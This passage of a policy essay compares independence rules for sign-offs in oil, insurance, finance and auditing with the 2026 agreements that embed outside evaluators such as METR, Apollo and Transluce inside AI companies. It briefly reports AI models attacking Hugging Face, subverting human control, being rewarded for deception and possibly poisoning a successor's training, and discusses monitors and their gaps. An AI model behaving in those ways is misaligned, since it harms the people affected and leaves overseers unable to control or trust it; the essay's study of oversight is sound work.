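Canadian regulators have nonetheless exempted some large producers with strong in-house teams. Guidance issued with the rule suggested exempting companies that produced more than 100,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day. The largest companies could therefore use the least independent signers, whereas the engineering standards call for more independence when the stakes are higher. The regulators reasoned that a big producer's own engineers may know its fields better than any consultant. A leading AI company could make the same argument, and its staff probably do know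 more than outsiders. However, the exemption was safer in oil because production eventually shows whether the engineers were right.

### An actuary's opinion on someone else's data

American property insurers file a yearly Statement of Actuarial Opinion under instructions from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body. The insurer's board appoints the actuary who signs it. The actuary may be an employee or a consultant, and the opinion must make clear which.

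The actuary usually relies on claims data that someone else has assembled, and must disclose this in the opinion by giving the name and position of the person who supplied the data, usually an officer of the insurer. She also states that she has evaluated the data for reasonableness and consistency and reconciled it with the claims history in the insurer's annual statement.

A check for reasonableness is weaker than an audit. If an insurer's open claims fell from 1,000 to 600 in a year when it sold as much insurance as the year before, the actuary should ask why. But she probably wouldn't notice that the claims department had always recorded serious injuries a few months late, because the figures would look consistent from year to year. The insurer's outside accountants therefore have to test the claims history as part of their audit. The officer is responsible for the data, the actuary for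 the estimate, and the accountants for checking that the recorded claims match the files.

An AI company could easily copy this division of work. A safety case's author would state who supplied the test results and whether she had compared them with the original logs herself. Readers would then know whom to question when a figure looked wrong. In Anthropic's 2025 report, where staff were mistaken about the company's own training, such a statement would have shown whether the author had checked the training records or relied on a colleague's memory.

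The actuary must also call the reserves reasonable, too low or too high, or else qualify her opinion or decline to give one. She states how large an error she would consider material and whether there is a significant risk of the reserves falling short by that much. For example, if an insurer's $400 million reserve is reasonable but claims could well exceed it by $40 million, the directors need to know both.

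### Executives who certify and accountants who examine

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to personally certify every quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. They must also take responsibility for the internal controls and tell the auditors and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by managers.

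Under Section 906, an executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't comply faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. The maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years if the executive does so wilfully.

The certification makes it hard for executives to claim that the controls were someone else's job, but they can still claim that nobody told them the numbers were false. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged with false certification. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over the fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. A civil court later ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. An AI executive who certified a safety case "to the best of my knowledge" would have the same defence, unless the rule also required specified people to give her certain information.

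The GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law of July 2025, requires both executive signatures and an outside check. It takes effect by January 2027. Issuers must back their tokens one for one with safe assets, such as cash and short-term Treasury debt, and publish their holdings each month. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify the monthly report to the regulator, and a registered accounting firm examines it. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces the same criminal penalties as under section 906.

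In an examination, the accountants must gather enough evidence to give an opinion with reasonable assurance, as they would in an audit. But an examination covers only the contents of one report, while an audit of the issuer's accounts would also cover its other debts, its income and its dealings with related companies. The act also requires a yearly audit of issuers with more than $50 billion of tokens outstanding, unless they already file audited accounts as public companies.

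A monthly report also describes the reserves at only one moment, and the issuer knows the date in advance. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that the stablecoin company Tether had received $382 million from its sister company Bitfinex on the morning accountants checked its balance in September 2017. That check was less thorough than the examinations the new law requires. Good accountants would probably ask where such a large, recent deposit came from, but they would have to look beyond the balance to notice it. A safety test of an AI model on an announced date is limited in a similar way, because the company could change the model's tools or safeguards the following week.

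### Management's word and employees' work

Financial auditors have detailed rules on how far they can rely on a company's own people. Under International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 580, managers must confirm in written representations that they have fulfilled their responsibility for the accounts, recorded all transactions and given the auditor all relevant information. The auditor has to obtain these representations but can't treat them as sufficient evidence for anything they cover. METR used its assurance checklists in a similar way.

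ISA 580 also requires an auditor to decline to give any opinion on the accounts if a manager won't sign a confirmation of these basic points, or if the auditor doubts the manager's integrity too seriously to rely on it. A company without an audit opinion may be unable to borrow or keep its shares listed, so the request is more than a formality. An AI company that refuses to complete an evaluator's checklist currently faces no such consequence unless the evaluator publicises the refusal.

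ISA 610, which covers the work of internal auditors, states that an internal audit team is never independent in the way an external auditor must be, however much freedom it has. The external auditor may still use the team's work, but only after confirming that the team's position in the company supports objectivity, that its members are competent, and that it works systematically.

The external auditor must do more of the work herself where it involves more judgement or a higher risk of serious error. She must also repeat some of the internal team's work and take sole responsibility for the final opinion. Under similar rules, an outside reviewer of an AI safety case could rely on employees for routine test scores after repeating a sample of the tests. She would have to judge for herself whether the remaining risk was low, the part companies most often decide alone.

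Auditors must still check a company's figures when it hires an outside expert. Purvis (2017) told petroleum engineers that changes to the auditing rules would make financial auditors examine the work of both employed and outside engineers much more closely. In 2018, the American audit regulator adopted requirements that auditors evaluate the specialist's methods and assumptions and test the company data behind them.

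### The safeguards these rules share

The rules come from very different trades, but many of their safeguards are alike, and most of them would fit an AI safety case.

| Safeguard | Example from another field | Version for an AI safety case |
|---|---|---|
| A named and qualified signer | The insurer's actuary | A named person with a published record of relevant work |
| A reporting line outside the project | SPE's separate audit group | A reviewer who reports to a board committee |
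| Protected pay and post | A budget the developers do not control | Bonuses that do not depend on launches, and dismissal only by the board |
| Data tested at source | Accountants' tests of claims records | Test scores compared with the original logs |
| Stated limits | The actuary's size of material error | The version, tools and users that the approval covers |
| Liability | Sections 302 and 906 | Penalties for knowingly false statements of fact |
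| Outside reperformance | ISA 610's repeated samples | A random sample of tests that an outsider reruns |

Rules about removal deserve more attention than they get in discussions of AI, because a reviewer who fears dismissal may never write an objection down. When an American insurer replaces its actuary, it must tell the state regulator within five business days. It must then report any disagreements it had with the former actuary in the previous two years, and ask the actuary for a letter stating whether the insurer's account is right. Under Canada's oil rule, a board that changes evaluators must similarly find out why and whether there was a dispute with management. Under such rules, an AI company could still replace a stubborn head of safety, but it would have to explain the change to someone outside management, who would also hear from the person leaving.

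Several of these safeguards also depend on one another. A protected reviewer who sees only a summary can't find an error in the logs, and an outsider who finds one needs someone with the power to stop the release.

### Grading one AI sign-off

Larkfield, an invented company, wants to let its new coding agent change the software that its own staff use. Nadia, who leads the team that trained the agent, wrote the safety case. Everyone at Larkfield owns shares that will probably rise if the agent works well. The table applies the engineering grades to possible reviewers, using the six ties described at the start: authorship, command, pay, equity, career and reliance on the company for information.

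| Reviewer | Grade met | What the change removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia herself | None | Nothing | Authorship, command, pay, equity and career |
| Omar, from Nadia's team | I1 | Authorship, if he did not help to write the case | A shared boss, pay, equity and career |
| Lena, from another research team | I2 | The shared direct boss | The same vice-president, pay, equity and career |
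| Tomas, from a safety department with its own budget that reports to the board | I3 | The research division's power over him | Pay from Larkfield, equity and career |
| Ruth, from an outside firm that Larkfield hires | IEC's independent organisation | Salary and equity | Fees, hopes of more work and reliance on Larkfield for information |
| Ruth, if a common fund assigns and pays her | The same | Fees from Larkfield | Reliance on Larkfield for information, and perhaps hopes of a job there |

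Lena meets I2 because her direct superior is different from Nadia's. But both superiors report to the same vice-president, who wants the launch, so Larkfield could comply with I2 without removing much pressure. The move from Lena to Tomas makes a much bigger difference, because the vice-president doesn't control Tomas's budget or prospects and can't overrule him to release the agent.

None of the ISO grades covers equity. That may be reasonable for a carmaker, because one brake controller rarely affects the share price. At an AI company, one model can account for much of the company's value, so a reviewer's shares could matter more to her independence than her reporting line. Larkfield could adopt the oil auditors' rule and bar anyone with shares from the final review, or at least pay Tomas in cash.

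Each change also means losing some knowledge. Omar knows how the tests work, while Ruth might need weeks to learn. ISO's sensible compromise lets a reviewer use less independent assistants, as long as they didn't produce the work themselves and the reviewer appraises their input. Tomas or Ruth could ask Omar to explain the logs and then judge the explanation for themselves.

Suppose also that a software fault recorded 30 of the agent's 400 safety tests as passes although they never ran. Any reviewer in the table who read only Nadia's summary would miss this, however independent they were. A reviewer who picked 40 of the tests at random and looked for the original logs would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one test that never ran. Omar could do this as well as Ruth, though readers would have better reason to believe that Ruth would report the problem.

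Larkfield would also have to decide which grade it needed. Sammarco and Fries list reasons to choose a higher one, including complexity, new technology, inexperience with similar designs and a lack of service history. All of these apply to the coding agent. For the most dangerous mining systems, Sammarco and Fries also recommend that a third party carry out follow-up assessments twice a year.

### Rules without agreed methods

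The main objection to copying these rules is that other fields developed them around methods that most practitioners accept and failures they can count. For a safety function in continuous use, SIL 4 means less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million hours without a failure, which a hundred thousand identical controllers would together accumulate in about four months. AI companies may replace a model within months. All copies of a model can also share the same flaw, so a million copies running without trouble are much weaker evidence than a million separate devices doing so.

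The objection is weaker against rules about who does the checking. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, but they can't reliably measure the chance of an unknown bug in complex software. IEC 61508 therefore relies on prescribed working methods and independent assessment for software. Its list of reasons for requiring a higher grade of independence implies that inexperience with a technology calls for more independence.

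Rules about what a signer concludes are much harder to apply to AI safety cases. When an actuary calls reserves "reasonable", the word has a fairly settled meaning in her profession, and another actuary can repeat the calculation. Two competent reviewers of an AI safety case might disagree completely about whether the risk is acceptable, with no accepted method to show which one made a mistake. A company could then choose the more lenient reviewer and truthfully call her independent. Assigning reviewers at random would help, but a company would still learn little from an unfavourable opinion that depended mainly on which reviewer it got.

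Srivastava (2026) points out in *R-BED* that American banking regulators replaced their guidance on checking financial models in April 2026 and left generative and agentic AI outside its scope. Srivastava proposes four levels of independence for evidence about AI systems, also labelled I0 to I3. A separate scale rates how well the evidence shows that a safeguard works, so a careful test by an employee can rank high on that scale but low on independence. Each piece of evidence would apply to a particular configuration of the system and have an expiry date. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the scheme improves decisions.

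Many of the rules borrowed from other fields can be applied without an agreed theory of AI risk. A signer can state which version of the model the team tested, who supplied the results, and whether she owns shares in the company, and an auditor can check each statement against existing records.

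## The terms on which outside evaluators work inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do serious damage while only employees are using it, for example by poisoning the training of its successor. And much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. Evaluators cannot check those procedures by querying the finished model.

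In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic announced an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture that month and one with METR in October. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that examines models' internal workings). The terms of these agreements differ widely.

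| Evaluator, and the company that chose it | Who pays | Other dealings between them | Scope | Access to systems and staff | Publication | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, chosen by Anthropic | METR, from donations | Earlier reviews, and free use of Anthropic's models | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto, and redactions only in preset categories | From October 2026 |
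| Accenture, chosen by Anthropic | Anthropic | A joint business group | Tests of models, alignment and safeguards | Comparable to an employee's, as planned | No agreed standard in September | Investment planned over five years |
| Apollo Research, chosen by OpenAI | Unclear | Earlier joint research | Four claims about whether models subvert human control | Agreed models and data, and employees whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, with redactions and an attestation clause | Four months |
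| METR, chosen by OpenAI | METR, from donations | Earlier evaluations, and free use of OpenAI's models | Misbehaviour in one large training run, with a test of monitors to follow | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After redactions | Unclear |
| Transluce, chosen by OpenAI | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Unclear | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | Own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Six weeks from early December |
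| Goodfire, chosen by OpenAI | Unclear | Reported takeover interest from OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work goes on | Unclear |

In every case, the company chose the evaluator. The reform that made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest stopped plants from both choosing and paying their auditors. The agreements with METR and Transluce deal only with payment.

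### Access and time

METR's access at Anthropic is the widest. Six of its employees have office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (in French) adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

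METR's team can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for other AI companies, but it intends to share them after an internal check when the stakes justify it. The team works separately from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and those researchers can't see the team's work.

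Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

OpenAI's agreements cover narrower questions. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR would set its own priorities within that run. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the work will be "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar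 questions.

Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting human control, whether hard tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo may see material including the relevant code, data and training results. Apollo can also query partly trained versions of the models. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo will find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps to this, since many unfavourable documents could also honestly be described as security risks.

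Transluce's pilot comes closest to checking OpenAI's sign-off itself, because its staff will read safety case documentation and judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report publicly what the team requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected the conclusions.

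Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to debug training runs and make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may be very useful, but someone who helps build a model's safeguards is badly placed to judge them later, because they would partly be judging their own work.

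The six people from Apollo will at least have more time than earlier outsiders did. Their four months come to about 500 working days in total. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. That is 18 working days among the three of them. They had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

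### Who decides what the public may read

Earlier in 2026 companies could still approve or edit what METR wrote about some of their models. METR (2026) noted in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. OpenAI also supplied some of the evidence, by updating its answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in September Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final wording.

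Anthropic gave up its veto for the embedded team. It can insist on redactions only in narrow categories it set in advance, and METR may say publicly that it finds the redactions excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research came under a separate, older arrangement, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish pointed out in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. That arrangement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and METR lost most of its best evidence. The new categories of redactable information might have saved some of it, because those reported so far, such as customer data and model architecture, would not obviously cover evidence about why research is speeding up. But Anthropic also regards details of training and computing power as commercially sensitive, so the next report on the subject will be a good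 test of how narrow the categories are.

OpenAI kept broader rights over Transluce's report. It will see the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that only OpenAI staff use. This is understandable, since such results could show competitors what OpenAI is about to release. But the models that attacked Hugging Face weren't public either, so the rule covers results about the kind of model that caused the most serious known incident.

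The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which makes the restriction less damaging. Directors who mostly learn about safety from management will have another source, and they have the power to act on what they learn. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve it.

### Apollo's attestation clause

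Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule about what OpenAI's employees tell Apollo's researchers. For example, an engineer might mention that a safety monitor was off for two weeks while staff used a new model.

OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo's researchers can listen to employees on the list, but they can't yet publish what those employees tell them.

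She can publish that the monitor was off if she establishes it independently, for example by finding a two-week gap in the monitoring logs. The finding is then Apollo's own, although OpenAI may still request redactions of confidential details. If the logs are outside her agreed access, she has to ask OpenAI to formally attest that the monitor was off. If OpenAI does so, she can publish the fact. If it declines, she can report that it declined and explain how this limits her conclusions, but she can't repeat what the engineer told her.

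Part of the outside finding therefore rests on internal attestation, because the reader has only OpenAI's word for that one fact, even though Apollo's name is on the report. Under Apollo's clause, the company's answer determines whether the public hears what the employee said. In its 2025 review of Anthropic, by contrast, METR collected the company's answers to a checklist and then asked to interview employees to find out whether the answers were right.

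The rule is reasonable because engineers repeat things they have heard from colleagues, and a casual remark may be out of date or wrong. A request for an attestation could make OpenAI check the claim, as METR's questions did at Anthropic. Courts restrict hearsay for a related reason: nobody can cross-examine the person who first made the statement. The rule also protects confidentiality. An employee who knows her words won't be published can explain how a system works without worrying about giving away a secret, so she may talk more freely.

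Unlike an engineer's casual remark, a formal statement also makes OpenAI answerable for its accuracy. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk could violate California's SB 53.

A refusal to attest is hard to interpret. Suppose employees tell Apollo 100 things it can't verify, and 80 of them are true. OpenAI rightly refuses to attest to the 20 false ones, but it also refuses to attest to 20 of the true ones because they are secret or embarrassing. Half of the 40 refusals then concern true statements, and a reader who knows only that OpenAI refused can't tell which statements those are.

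OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving a reason each time, such as that the statement is false, that it is true but secret, or that nobody knows whether it is true. Apollo could also send the original statement to the board's committee, as Transluce will do with its unredacted findings. Apollo could treat the attestations OpenAI does give as financial auditors treat written representations, and keep looking for other evidence. At a minimum, it could mark each claim in its reports that depends only on OpenAI's word.

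Apollo Research secured the right to explain such limits, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. The right is valuable because readers who know what the evaluator could not check can discount its conclusions, although they still can't recover the missing facts.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

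On 12 September Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of this.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where much of a company's real discussion takes place. She says interviews with employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing."

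The most convincing evidence about access comes from the evaluators, who have reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo argued in September that meaningful external testing requires the same access as an employee, and it describes its own agreement as a first step towards broader rights. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that limits on Apollo's access could leave it unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. Apollo had described most of these limits in November, so they are probably not new.

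Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, wrote that assessors can use some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers have, and that these are the most important ones for assessing timely safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

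Starting with narrow access makes some sense. An evaluator who wants to know whether one training run rewarded deception doesn't need the whole company's messages, and every extra account is another way for a secret to leak. But narrow access works only if the evaluator already knows where the problem is. If the problem is in a different training run, or in a conversation between two managers, an evaluator who keeps to the agreed scope will probably never hear about it.

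OpenAI hasn't yet kept its promise of "employee-like access" on any ordinary reading of the phrase. Mowshowitz agrees, although he is glad the pilots exist and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. Mother Jones is harsher and argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Mother Jones has a reason to be unfriendly, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its main complaints are easy to check against the evaluators' own announcements.

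Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access than in the six-week pilot, but they haven't finalised the details. If the second agreement has much the same limits as the first, it will be harder to describe them as a cautious start.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the firm's work at Anthropic, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluations directly, and the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide.

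The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter rules out evaluators who do other significant business with the company they evaluate. Accenture almost certainly fails this condition, since a joint business group would be hard to call insignificant.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could meet the second condition on size alone. If it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion in fees, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

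But a client can be small for a firm and very important to the office or team that serves it. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was a major client of the Houston office that audited it. Faculty is a small part of Accenture and could come to rely on Anthropic in the same way. Accenture's consultants also help customers adopt Claude, and a damning report from Faculty could make that work harder to sell.

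There are good reasons to use a firm like Accenture. Nonprofit evaluators are small, and several AI companies now want their time. Accenture already sees how large businesses use AI, which is where many failures will appear. Anthropic has also openly acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

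The nonprofits also have ties to the companies. METR takes no fees, but NDTV reports that it uses the companies' free models for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. This tie is much weaker than Accenture's, though a company could still make METR's other work more expensive by ending the free access.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. If the cooling-off period stops assessors from joining OpenAI soon after they finish, it would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, which refusing fees does not address.

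Anthropic also emphasises that evaluators do not take over its responsibility for the safety of its models. An Anthropic executive would therefore still be the one to sign off, whatever Accenture or METR found.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators, but OpenAI attributes the dismissals to how the employees handled confidential information. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical point of contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

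The two explanations may overlap. An employee who helps an evaluator will often handle confidential information, and the disagreement could be over whether a particular disclosure was allowed. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the employees shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share.

Korbak later called Altman's September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to withdraw quietly. OpenAI had just dismissed him, so he has a grievance, but he had also seen an outside investigation from within the company and knew what the evaluators had needed. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the dismissals as evidence of the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out and so writes as their supporter.

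Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, the remaining staff may become less open with evaluators. Employees who don't know the details have seen a colleague who worked closely with evaluators lose his job, and they may decide to answer evaluators' questions but volunteer nothing.

A list of approved contacts could help with this, because an employee on it would know that the company wants her to talk. But the company would also know whom to suspect if something unwelcome appeared in a report. SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the authority to deal with the danger, but not those who report to outside evaluators. OpenAI could protect them by promising in a written contract not to punish anyone for giving an evaluator accurate information within an agreed scope.

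### What pledges and laws add

OpenAI links its agreements to a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its statement that the assessments support its obligations under the Accord. Anthropic signed the Accord too. The pilots can satisfy the Accord and still break Altman's promise, because the Accord commits companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator, while Altman promised a particular level of access. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that let its agreements lapse would mainly risk embarrassment.

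California law lets AI companies decide whether to use outside evaluators, but requires them to disclose how they use them. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new frontier model, must report how far outside evaluators were involved. An earlier draft would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030, but lawmakers removed this requirement before passing the bill.

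Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it can't find qualified evaluators despite reasonable efforts. The second exception is probably necessary while there are so few evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help train more.

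Two California bills tried to build up a supply of trustworthy auditors. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, partly on the basis of their independence from the AI industry. Developers with a certificate would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injuries, which would have encouraged them to seek certification but also to look for the most lenient certifier, as Gujarat's plants could.

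The 2025 text of AB 1405 proposed that, from 2027, anyone carrying out AI audits under state law would first have to enrol with a state agency, and that the public could report auditors for misconduct. A register gives regulators a record of who did the audits, which would be useful if several companies' models failed after audits by the same firm. Neither proposal would by itself have forced a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

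### Levels of assurance

Readers also need a way to compare audits. Evaluators on a six-week visit and a permanent team with full access can both report finding no serious problems, but the permanent team's report deserves much more confidence.

Researchers have proposed a scale of AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of the company's information on trust. Higher levels require deeper access and more checking of the company's claims. At AAL-4, auditors verify claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The researchers recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

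Nobody has formally graded the agreements of autumn 2026 on this scale. Transluce's pilot looks like AAL-1, since it lasts six weeks and covers tests that OpenAI selected. METR's position at Anthropic could support a higher grade, because its team can follow decisions as the company makes them and question the people involved.

Apollo's attestation clause would be unsuitable at the top of the scale, because a company that wanted to deceive its auditors could attest to something false or decline to attest to something true. Apollo could then publish the engineer's contrary account only if it found independent proof.
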